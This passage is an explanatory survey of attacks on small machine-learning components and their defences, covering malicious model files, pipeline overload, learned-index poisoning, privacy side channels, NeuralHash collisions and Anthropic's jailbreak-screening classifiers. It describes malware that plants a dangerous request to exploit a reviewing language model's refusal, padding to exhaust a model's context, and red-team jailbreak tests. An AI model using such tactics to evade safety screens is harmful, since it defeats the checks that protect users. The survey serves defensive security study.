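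JFrog has a commercial interest in finding fault with other scanners, but Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern. The same function accounted for 91% of the risky function calls they found, and none of those uses was malicious. Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog describes a model that passed as safe because it contained no malicious code itself, but it downloaded another model that did.

Most of these counts don't measure how many people loaded a malicious file. Download counts measure only how widely developers use risky formats. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. According to Kellas and colleagues, about 1.7 billion of these came from repositories that also offered SafeTensors. Many users may therefore never have loaded the pickle version.

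Kellas's team also built a defence that analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still misuse a permitted function, as happened with Keras.

### Is insecure software the likelier route?

The May 2020 Schneier on Security essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* argues that most attackers will target the ordinary software around a model. Researchers can put stickers on a stop sign to make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. Someone who broke into the system could swap the two labels, and a more robust model would not prevent this. The essay compares this with encryption, where attackers seldom break the mathematics because the surrounding software is easier to break.

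The comparison works less well for a model that judges input from attackers. Good encryption is very hard to break, so attackers have to go around it, but phishers have confused a commercial detector by blurring a logo, without needing to break into the company's servers. The essay partly accepts this objection, noting that fooling a model means using the system much as its designers intended, which is safer for the attacker than hacking a computer and may be easier to repeat on a large scale. It also predicts that models will become more secure until the software is clearly the weakest link, but the slow progress on image classifiers suggests this could take a long time.

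The claim that software flaws account for most attacks is plausible but unproven. The essay contains no counts of real attacks, and counts from other sources are hard to compare because researchers measured malicious model files and evasive phishing pages in different ways. Victims may also never notice either kind of attack.

Whether an attacker is more likely to fool a model or to attack its file and the code around it depends on what they want. Fooling a spam model helps someone who wants to deliver spam, but running code on the server is useful to almost any criminal because the server may hold passwords or customer records. A model that sorts holiday photos may be hardly worth fooling, but its image parser and model file could still be worth attacking. A component can therefore be a security risk even if its output can't matter.

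### When a small model needs less software

A small model file can run the same malicious code as a large one. Small models may arrive in riskier formats, because scikit-learn models are traditionally saved with pickle or a tool built on it. A narrow task reduces these risks only if the team simplifies the software to match.

A team could store the 1,001 parameters of the linear model with 1,000 features in a plain text file and calculate the score with a short loop, without installing a machine learning library. The loader could reject any file that doesn't contain exactly 1,001 finite numbers. An attacker who replaced the file could still change the model's predictions, but would have much less opportunity to run code.

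Some more complex models can be stored in a similarly simple form. Digregorio and colleagues note that XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save its models as JSON without executable code because they all share a fixed structure. A small model may also need no network access and few permissions, which makes it easier to isolate from the rest of the system.

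## Can a component be used to overload a system or leak its data?

An attacker may use a component to slow the host system down, stop it working or learn something private from it. These attacks can succeed without the component letting anything malicious through, and some work even when it makes no mistakes.

### How one detector creates work for other models

Many systems first run a model that needs little compute and use its output to decide how much work later models do. A traffic-monitoring system might use a detector to find people and vehicles in each camera image, then send each person to a face-recognition model and each vehicle to a model that reads number plates. These later models have almost no work when the road is empty and a lot during a traffic jam.

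Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked systems of this kind. They write the cost of component v on input x as

C(v, x) = c_v · g_v(o_v),

where c_v is the cost of one run, o_v is the number of items detected and g_v is the rule that decides how many of them go forward for processing. The total cost of an input is the sum over every component it reaches.

In the traffic example, reading one number plate takes 332 GFLOPs (billion arithmetic operations) and recognising one face takes 10.4. If an attacker makes the detector report 80 vehicles that aren't there, the plate reader has to do 80 × 332 = 26,560 GFLOPs of extra work. Eighty false people would add only 832 GFLOPs, so the attacker has to choose which mistake to cause as well as how many. This attack sends as many jobs as possible to the model that needs the most computation, whereas the attack on Gmail steered a file away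 from the right scanner.

AESOP first estimates how much an attacker could increase the load on each route through the system, and picks the route with the largest increase. It then uses gradients to alter the image, changing each colour value by at most 4%, so that the detector reports many objects of the kind sent down that route. Earlier attacks made the detector report many false objects without accounting for where the system sent them next.

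With full access to the models, AESOP increased computation most on a road-surveillance pipeline, by 2,407 times, compared with 117 times for the best attack on the detector alone. Processing one image took 5.8 seconds instead of 0.022. On a smart-home pipeline, computation rose 870 times but the response took only twice as long, because a language model already accounted for most of the response time. An operator might notice that attack from the higher computing bill before noticing any delay.

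In the gray-box setting, the attacker knew how the pipeline fitted together but not the models' parameters, and built the altered images using a substitute detector. The largest increase in this setting was 58 times, with the smaller of the two detectors tested. A pipeline with a small detector does less work on ordinary images, so the same number of false objects increases its work by a larger factor. A smaller detector may save money without making the system harder to overload.

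These multipliers are rough. The five baseline pipelines used models with untrained weights, so their results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could make a working detector report hundreds of false cars. Li and colleagues also give three different figures for their baseline traffic pipeline: 329, 983 and 1,254 times.

### What the defences restored

Only one version, a more realistic traffic pipeline, used trained models throughout. The team measured how fast it processed ten images under several settings, including batching and a limited queue. Batching runs the plate reader on several detections at once. The limited queue holds up to 100 waiting items and discards any that arrive when it is full.

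| Images and settings | Images per second | Plate-reader runs | Detections discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attacked, batching and a higher confidence threshold | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attacked, batching and a limited queue | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |

Ten attacked images took half an hour instead of 17 seconds. The limited queue restored the speed to about 60% of normal by discarding 96.7% of the detections. Li and colleagues argue that a real traffic monitor would lose real vehicles at the same rate, since the queue can't distinguish them from false detections. This is plausible for vehicles that arrive while the queue is full. But every image in this test was attacked, so most of the discarded detections were false, and the team didn't test the limited queue on a mix of attacked and ordinary images.

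The tests of other defences did include mixtures of attacked and ordinary images. Without a defence, one attacked image in 100 cut the speed by about half, from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Batching and a higher threshold raised the speed to 0.69, slightly above that of the undefended pipeline on ordinary images, although the plate reader still did more than ten times its usual work. With ten attacked images in 100, the speed with the same settings was only 0.11. Ordinary engineering measures like these can therefore maintain the speed under an occasional attack of this kind, but not a sustained one.

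The problem can arise even when the detector makes no errors. If a website runs the same pipeline on uploaded photos, someone could upload a genuine photo of a car park with 80 cars. The detector would identify every car correctly, and the plate reader would still use 26,560 GFLOPs. A baseline system with no detector, which ran the plate reader once on each whole image, would use 332 GFLOPs per image regardless of the contents. Adding the detector might reduce the average computation per image, but it would also let an attacker choose how much computation an image requires.

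### Learned indexes and chosen data

A database checks a learned index's predictions, so badly chosen records can't make the database return a wrong answer, but they can make the index slow or large.

Suppose a database stores its records in order of a numerical key. In the simplest learned index, a linear model predicts the position of key k as

wk + b.

If the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, their positions are 1 to 10, and the line k/10 predicts the position of each key k exactly. If an attacker adds the keys 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, every key from 20 upwards moves five places along, and no straight line comes within two positions of every key.

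Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) were the first to study this kind of poisoning, in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. They chose the added keys to make the model's mean squared error as large as possible. The error rose by up to 100 times for a single linear model and by up to 300 times for a two-stage index, in which one model picks which of many linear models to use.

Lookup times would probably grow by a smaller factor than these errors. Mean squared error squares each miss, so a hundredfold increase means the model typically misses by about ten times as much. A binary search halves the remaining range at each step, so it needs only three or four more steps to search a range ten times as wide. Kornaropoulos and colleagues couldn't measure lookup times, because the fast code for the original learned index wasn't public.

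*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) measured how a later attack affected both the size and speed of an index. The PGM-index divides the keys into segments and fits a separate line to each, starting a new segment whenever a line would misplace a key by more than a fixed number of positions. This limits how long the final search can take, so the attackers tried to force the index to use more segments. They knew every key in the database and added 10% more keys before the database built the index.

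The table compares the poisoned index with a conventional index (a B+-tree) built on the same poisoned data. Times are per lookup, in millionths of a second.

| Dataset | Growth of learned index | Learned index after attack | B+-tree after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 2.5 times | 10.5 MB, 0.96 | 62.3 MB, 0.95 |
| Osmc | 1.5 times | 15.7 MB, 1.03 | 62.3 MB, 0.93 |
| Face | 1.5 times | 5.9 MB, 0.78 | 15.6 MB, 0.80 |
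| YCSB | 120 times | 1.2 MB, 0.79 | 15.6 MB, 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 6.7 times | 1.4 MB, 0.85 | 15.6 MB, 0.80 |

The attack made the learned index up to 120 times larger and up to 22% slower. The B+-tree grew by 10%, only as much as the data did, and its speed barely changed. Even after the attack, the learned index was smaller than the B+-tree on all five datasets and nearly as fast or slightly faster on most of them. An operator who had replaced a B+-tree with this index would lose much of the benefit after such an attack, but would seldom end up worse off.

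The strict form of the claim probably still fails here. On the Osmc data, the two indexes were about equally fast before the attack, and afterwards the learned one was about 11% slower. An attacker could therefore cause a delay that the same added keys wouldn't have caused with the older index. The weak form looks reasonable, since the delay is 100 nanoseconds per lookup. Sato and colleagues also proved that, at the usual settings, each added key can create at most one new segment, so an operator can calculate a limit on the damage in advance.

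### An index that keeps adapting

ALEX, a learned index that retrains and reorganises itself as new records arrive, has no such guarantee. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, exploited this in two main ways.

The first attack uses up memory. When part of the index becomes too slow, ALEX splits it by dividing its range of keys in half. If an attacker inserts the same key many times, all the copies land in the same half, so the split doesn't help. ALEX keeps splitting, and the table it uses to find each part grows exponentially. A few hundred insertions exhausted the computer's memory. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the index's contents, but the database had to allow duplicate keys.

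The second attack uses up processing time. The attacker inserts runs of consecutive numbers that don't fit ALEX's linear models, so ALEX keeps retraining the models. This reduced the number of operations the database completed per second by a factor of up to 1,641, although the attacker's insertions made up at most 10% of the workload.

Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found much smaller effects on the same index. Adding keys before the index was built slowed lookups by at most 3%, while adding them once the index was running made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. However, Jue timed only the lookups after each batch of insertions, which leaves out the time ALEX spends retraining, the main cause of delay in the second attack by Yang and colleagues. Randomly chosen keys often did as much damage by the end as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index, so an attacker may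 not need much skill.

A B-tree needs only about 30 comparisons to find one key among a billion, whichever keys an attacker adds. Replacing a B-tree with ALEX would therefore refute the strict form for any database that accepts duplicate keys from strangers. Some hash tables, another common way to store records, are less safe than B-trees, because an attacker who chooses the right keys can make them as slow as searching a list from the beginning. Yang and colleagues say the shared databases that would be most exposed to attacks on learned indexes do not yet use such indexes, so these are laboratory results and not evidence of attacks on real products.

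### Setting off a filter on purpose

Attackers sometimes benefit from setting off a security filter, though they usually try to avoid it. In August 2026, the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put a request for help with making a nuclear weapon into a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors.

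The request was in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. ESET believes the group expected a language model to check the code. Developers train many such models to refuse dangerous requests, so the model might have stopped before it reached the malicious part.

ESET doesn't claim that the trick worked, and the trick targeted a language model's safety mechanism, which a small malware classifier doesn't have. But a similar tactic could work against any filter if the attacker benefits from what the system does after an alarm or a failure. If the email service delivers an attachment whenever its scanner stops without an answer, a sender only has to make the scanner stop. If the service blocks the attachment instead, stopping the scanner doesn't help that sender, but it might help someone who wants to keep legitimate mail from arriving.

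Suppose a shopping site automatically hides any product page that its spam model flags, and the model's input includes the page's customer reviews. A rival seller could get the page hidden by posting a review full of typical spam phrases, and the model would be correct that the page contained spam. Poisoning a filter's training mail can also block legitimate messages, but the rival doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained and can time the attack for the busiest shopping day of the year.

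False alarms can also hide a real attack. Suppose a company's analysts can investigate 200 alerts a day, and its intrusion detector normally raises 150. If an attacker uses harmless traffic to set off another 3,850, the total rises to 4,000, and analysts who pick alerts at random will investigate only 5% of those caused by real attacks. The company might respond by making the detector less sensitive, which would let more attacks through without an alert.

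ESET also describes a malicious software package that repeated one sentence tens of thousands of times before its harmful code, apparently to fill the limited amount of text that a language model can consider at once. A small model that reads a fixed number of bytes can't be overloaded this way, but it may never read the harmful part of the file.

### What a model reveals about its data

A model can reveal private information even when all its answers are correct. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

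The attack works because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker can train several similar models, some with the target record and some without, and check which group's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's.

Model copying, also called model extraction, means using a model's outputs to build a similar one. It can take away a company's commercial advantage, and it can make evasion easier, as researchers showed with the Proofpoint mail filter.

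### Filters that leak more than the model

The software around a model can leak much more than the model does. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed this first with deduplication, the removal of repeated examples from training data. Developers use it partly to protect privacy, because models memorise repeated examples more easily. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular photo is in the training data, and the system deletes every copy of any repeated image:

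1. The attacker adds a copy of the photo with the wrong label.
2. If the original is already there, deduplication removes both. If it isn't, the attacker's copy stays, and the model trains on the wrong label.
3. The attacker shows the finished model the photo. If the model has not learned the wrong label, the original was probably in the training data.

The team tested this on classifiers that sort small images into ten classes, so the result applies directly to narrow models. The attack identified 98.0% of the photos that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that weren't. At the same false-positive rate, a standard attack without an added photo identified 2.7%. With one mislabelled photo added but no deduplication, the attack identified 4.0%, so deduplication caused most of the leak.

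The attack was weaker, at 40.9%, when the system kept one copy of each repeated image. When the system also removed near-duplicates and kept one, an attacker who added eight slightly different versions of the photo reached 90.4%. All these attacks require the attacker to be able to add training data. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplicating large datasets, because memorised duplicates are a greater privacy risk.

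Deduplication also undermined a mathematical privacy guarantee. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result. Apart from a small allowance, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 2.7 for ε = 1. But when the team added 256 near-copies of one image, the presence of the original determined whether deduplication removed them. The whole system's actual ε was then at least 7.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,800. The training method worked as intended, but its guarantee covered only the data left after deduplication.

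Filters on a model's output can also reveal what was in its training data. Some coding assistants block any output that matches their training data. If an assistant never produces a piece of text that it would otherwise be very likely to produce, the filter is probably blocking it, so the text was probably in the training data. Researchers used this method to estimate that GitHub Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

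In a simulation, the researchers added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list of training text but didn't train the language model on them, so any leak had to come from the filter. By testing possible continuations one piece at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, at roughly 340,000 queries per key. Such an attack would be slow, and a service might notice that many queries.

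Preprocessing can also reveal training data. Language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from the training text. One attack recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary, including Reddit usernames, by measuring how much text fitted into the model's limited input. It took about 820 million queries, so it is more a proof of principle than a practical threat.

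### When a defence reveals other people's inputs

Query attacks on a classifier often send many similar images, so one defence keeps a fingerprint of every image that users submit and rejects any close match. It compares each image with those from all users, so that attackers can't evade it by spreading their queries over several accounts. An attacker can therefore submit a photo to find out whether someone else has already submitted it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, and correctly determined whether each one had been submitted. An attacker might also submit a copy of someone else's image first, so that the defence rejects the owner's upload.

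Keeping separate records for each user would stop this leak, but an attacker with many accounts could then get around the defence. The designer has to decide whether the leak or the evasion would do more harm.

The leak comes from the shared record, not machine learning itself. An ordinary program that rejected repeated uploads would reveal the same thing, and cloud storage services that save only one copy of identical files have had similar problems. Adding a classifier might reveal nothing new if the system already compared uploads across users, but adding this defence to a service that kept no such record would create a new leak. How much these attacks can reveal also depends on the data. A road-sign reader that trains on public photographs and keeps no record of its inputs can leak little except its own parameters, but a spam filter trained on customers' mail may reveal who wrote to whom.

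## Which designs limit the damage when a component fails?

A team that expects attacks on a component can train it to resist them or design the host system so that the component's mistakes do little harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should work on the system's design first.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

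Raff and colleagues compare what an ordinary model's errors cost with what a robust model's errors cost. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The formulas assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The average costs per input are then

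ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, Ap is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Few robust models are that accurate. In Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers, robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

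Training a robust model can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, according to Raff and colleagues. This matters less for many narrow components, because they take little computation to train. Magika took about a week to train on one graphics card, so a hundredfold increase would mean nearly two years on one card. That is a large expense for a small company but not for Google.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both errors cost the same, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, whereas a fraudster will probably have moved it abroad. Rearranging the formulas shows that the robust model is cheaper to run when

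cₐ/cₙ > z(1 − p) / (p(A − z)).

With a loss of 7.6 points and the other numbers unchanged, the right-hand side is about 8.6, so a robust model would be worth using if a successful attack cost more than about nine times as much as an ordinary mistake. If the model stopped only 74% of attacks, like the best CIFAR-10 model, that threshold would rise to about ten. A stolen password could easily cost a company ten times as much as a misfiled newsletter.

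The calculation also treats p, the share of attacks, as fixed. But someone who finds a reliable bypass will use it more often or sell it to others, so p depends partly on how easy the model is to fool. An estimate of p made before anyone has found a bypass may be much too low.

### Where the average company is a poor guide

For the average company, Raff and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker could evade a model without having its parameters. They consider data leaks solvable with differential privacy, and poisoning mostly unrealistic. They call white-box attacks, which require the parameters, impractical because an attacker who could steal them would usually have easier ways to do harm.

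They make exceptions for banks and other valuable targets, for governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also accept that a robust model may be necessary when customers can take the product apart, and they consider it one of the few workable remedies in Cylance's case.

Security components often fall outside the average case in other ways. The attack on Gmail was a white-box attack, but it didn't require stealing the parameters because Google had published them. Poisoning is also more realistic for a spam filter than for most models. Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each training example and its label to reveal later tampering. Signatures would not expose a spammer's poisoned email, because the spammer writes it before anyone signs it and the label "spam" is correct. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this route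 and expect it to require a more powerful attack, but Nelson's team needed only about a hundred very long emails.

Their argument about Proofpoint is also weak. They say its mail filter needed no remedy because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the system, but their source for this is the company's own response.

The argument is more convincing when a simpler check can replace the model. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A face recogniser that resisted adversarial examples might still have accepted a good deepfake. Raff and colleagues suggest the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key.

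### Limiting what an error can do

Least authority means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. A file-type model only needs to read bytes and return a label, so it can run in a process with no network access and no way to open other files. If someone tampers with the model file so that it runs malicious code, that code can do much less than it could in an unrestricted process.

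Designers can also limit what the component's output is allowed to do. An email service could use the file-type label to add scanners but never to remove one. A company could let its network monitor block an address for ten minutes and require a person to approve any longer block. An attacker could still get a customer blocked for ten minutes, and a real intruder could return after ten minutes, so the right limit depends on which does more damage.

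Keeping an older check alongside a new model preserves whatever protection the older check gave, but running both costs more and combines their false alarms. A team that wants to retire the older check can first run both and examine the harmful inputs that only the older one catches. Finding none doesn't prove the older check is unnecessary, because attackers may have had no reason to send such inputs while it was running.

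**Safe defaults.** A system can take a more cautious action when a component has low confidence. Suppose a mail service normally runs one scanner per file, but runs twenty when the file-type model has low confidence. If that happens for 2% of files, the service runs an average of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 scanners per file, which is 38% more work. This works well for errors the model makes with low confidence, but an attacker may be able to produce a wrong label with high confidence, as lebr0nli's Linux program did with Magika. An attacker could also send many ambiguous files to increase the service's costs.

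Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or other registration so that an attacker can't easily open new accounts to test a model. They also suggest retraining every few months so that a bypass stops working. Limiting queries helps most against automated searches. It would do less against attackers like the winners of the phishing contest, who needed fewer than five queries per evasion.

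Limiting how many inputs one component can send to the next sets a firm maximum on the downstream work an attacker can cause. If the traffic system sends at most 20 vehicles per image to the plate reader, the plate reader can never do more than 20 × 332 = 6,640 GFLOPs of work per image, whatever the attacker does to the detector. The same limit means that the plate reader will miss 60 of the cars in a genuine photo of 80.

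A company can also estimate how often attacks happen by having auditors carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs. This estimate covers only attacks that the auditors recognise, and 0.1% of a million emails a day is still 1,000 attacks.

### Why a second check has to fail differently

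Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful inputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, adding the second check has very different effects depending on how the system combines them:

| Rule | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either check flags the input | 1% | 2% |
| Block only if both checks flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

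The designer has to decide which error is worse. The designer of a car that remembers every sign it detects has made a similar choice.

Errors are rarely independent, because two checks often find the same inputs difficult. If each misses a share q of harmful inputs and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two models each fail with probability q = 10%, the probability that both fail is 1% when the correlation ρ between their failures is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. A second model trained on the same data as the first may therefore add little protection, because the two may tend to fail together.

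Two checks that rarely miss the same ordinary malware may still fail together under attack, because an attacker can search for a file that both will miss. An attacker with access to both models can add their losses together and follow the gradient of the sum. Similarly, an altered traffic cone fooled both a camera and a lidar.

A second check is more useful if the attacker can't fool it with the same change, or can't find out what it does. A spam service could combine a model that classifies the message text with one that uses the sender's history, because rewording a message doesn't change how long the sender has had an account. The secret key that Gmail uses to scramble files has a similar purpose.

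### Apple's plan to match photos

In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photos uploaded to iCloud with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple designed the system on the assumption that one component, NeuralHash, would sometimes fail. NeuralHash is a neural network that turns a photo into a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the photo. The network produces 128 numbers, and each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a fixed boundary those numbers fall on.

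NeuralHash is a trained network, so an attacker can use its gradients even though it compares images and doesn't classify what they show. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) states that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier", which is fair in that sense.

The published design had four stages:

1. The phone compares each photo's hash with an encrypted database and uploads the result in a form that Apple can't yet read.
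2. Once an account has about 30 matches, Apple can decrypt a small version of each matching photo.
3. A different perceptual hash checks these small versions, in order to reject photos that someone has altered to match in NeuralHash.
4. A person looks at them, and reports the account only if they really show abuse.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. It cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million when it set the threshold at 30 matches. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in 10³², far below Apple's target of one in a trillion per account.

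The threshold is much less effective against an attacker, which is why the other stages matter. Someone who can alter an innocent photo to match the database has to do it 30 times instead of once and get all 30 photos into the victim's library. The blog Educated Guesswork also counts the secrecy of the database as a countermeasure, but points out that an attacker who has an image from the database can calculate its hash.

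### What researchers found in NeuralHash

The component was easy to fool. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), researchers extracted the network from a Mac and attacked it, using 20,580 dog photos as a harmless stand-in for the secret database. They altered 10,000 other images, trying to make each one match the dog photo with the closest hash, and got an exact hash match for about 90% of them. Most changes were hard to see.

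The team also tried the opposite attack, changing an image so that its hash no longer matched, and succeeded every time. Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is for perceptual hashes. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, conclude that existing perceptual hashes are probably not robust enough, but *Robustness Of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms To Hash-evasion And Hash-inversion Attacks* reports significant robustness in NeuralHash and two other algorithms.

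False matches also occur without any attack. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), hashed 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of different-looking photos with the same hash. The first pair appeared after about 70,000 photos, whereas with an ideal 96-bit hash, a false match would be expected only after about 280 trillion. An equally large set of photos without people produced no false matches.

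Part of the explanation is that the hash's bits were also not independent. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits took the same value in more than 65% of photos, and about 14% of the pairs of bits agreed or disagreed noticeably more often than independent bits would. The researchers estimate that the hash distinguished faces only as well as an ideal hash of about 31 bits would.

These results can't be compared directly with Apple's three false matches in 100 million. Apple compared each photo with a fixed database, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for matches between any two photos in a set containing about 20 billion pairs. Their 12 matches are about one per 1.6 billion pairs. If the same rate applied, an innocent person with 10,000 photos of faces would have about six false matches against a database of a million face images. The chance of 30 or more would be about four in a trillion, which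 is higher than Apple's target but still very small.

This calculation probably uses too high a rate, because the celebrity photos are mostly similar portraits. But it again assumes that errors are independent. Someone with hundreds of photos of the same child might get several false matches together, which would make a total of 30 much more likely.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that the threshold and human review could greatly reduce false accusations. They found that NeuralHash gave different hashes to about 65% of the near-identical face photos they had identified. Accepting close hashes as well as identical ones would catch more of these photos, but it would also produce more false matches. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

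Apple's later stages can correct a false match but not a missed one. The system reports an account only if every stage confirms the match, which is the "both checks" rule in the table. An innocent photo altered to match still has to get past a second hash and a human reviewer, who will see that it is innocent. An abusive image that NeuralHash fails to match never reaches the later stages. Apple's list of security requirements includes rejecting false matches but not resisting evasion.

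Human review also creates workload and privacy problems. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* warns that attackers could use false matches to overload the system. If forged photos in 10,000 accounts got past the second hash, reviewers would have to view at least 300,000 private pictures.

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, so outsiders never got to test the full system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed.

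### Classifiers with guarantees

A robust component is easier to rely on if someone can prove which attacks it resists. A monotonic classifier guarantees that adding content to a file can never lower the file's suspicion score. In a linear model, this means no feature has a negative weight and adding content can never reduce a feature's value.

Suppose a malicious file scores +3, and an attacker adds 1,000 harmless words that each lower the score by 0.01. In an ordinary model, the score falls to −7 and the file gets through. In a monotonic model, it stays at +3 or rises. A monotonic model would have stopped Skylight from disguising malware by adding text from a video game, provided that adding text couldn't reduce any of the model's features. A count of suspicious strings meets that condition, but the share of strings that are suspicious doesn't, because adding harmless strings lowers it.

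Íncer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested a monotonic classifier in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, using more than a million programs from VirusTotal. With 1% false alarms, it caught 62% of malware newer than its training data, about 13% lower than an unrestricted model. Some loss is likely because a monotonic model can't treat anything, such as a trusted publisher's signature, as evidence of safety. The guarantee covers attackers who add harmless content, but not those who remove or disguise suspicious content.

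Certified robustness gives a different guarantee, that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtain it by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has at least a probability P of being chosen for a noisy copy, no change smaller than

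R = σΦ⁻¹(P)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the straight-line distance between the two images when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and P = 99%, R is about 0.58.

The method certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a large image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Running that model would use up much of the computing power a designer saved by choosing a small component.

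The distance the guarantee covers is also very small in practice. A standard 224 × 224 colour image contains about 150,000 values, and a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by only 0.13% of its range. The guarantee does not cover a phisher who blurs a logo or a spammer who adds fifty words.

### Screens around a language model

Companies also use classifiers to protect much larger models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two that screen for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. One checks requests to Anthropic's language model and the other checks its answers. Each has a single task, though both are themselves language models.

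Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 attack prompts that it had generated automatically. The language model alone blocked 14% of them, and the system with classifiers blocked more than 95%. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. Attackers have still got past classifiers of this kind, including in a public test that Anthropic ran in February 2025.

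*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the successor, which runs a lightweight screen on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. Anthropic reports that the system uses a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and that it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

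The lightweight screen includes a linear model that reads the language model's internal calculations. An attacker can't set those numbers directly and can only choose words that might change them, so the linear attack described at the start of the evasion discussion is harder to apply here. But the screen also acts as a router, so any attack it misses never reaches the compute-heavy classifier. If the screen misses 5% of attacks and the classifier misses 2% of the attacks it receives, the system misses 5% + 0.95 × 2%, or 6.9%. Improving the classifier could never bring this below 5%, so the screen has to send on anything slightly suspicious.

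These results are more informative than a benchmark because people with a financial incentive spent thousands of hours on the attacks. But Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself, and it counted an attack as successful only if a single method got every question answered. That standard is demanding, since an attacker who needs only one answer may have an easier task.

### Do defences combine?

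A team may want one component to resist evasion, poisoning and data leaks, but defences against these can interfere with each other. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) found this in *Landseer* by testing more than 700 combinations of 11 defences on a small image classifier. They started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code and six others failed to run because of bugs the researchers couldn't fix.

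Combining adversarial training with either differential privacy or a method that removes backdoors after training made at least one of the two combined measures less effective. Adversarial training also weakened watermarks, hidden marks that help an owner prove that someone has copied a model.

When a team applies a defence can matter as much as the defence's purpose. Removing unusual examples from the data before adversarial training improved both defences, but removing backdoors after it caused a conflict. When a team cleaned and watermarked the data before training, the order of the steps affected how well the watermark worked.

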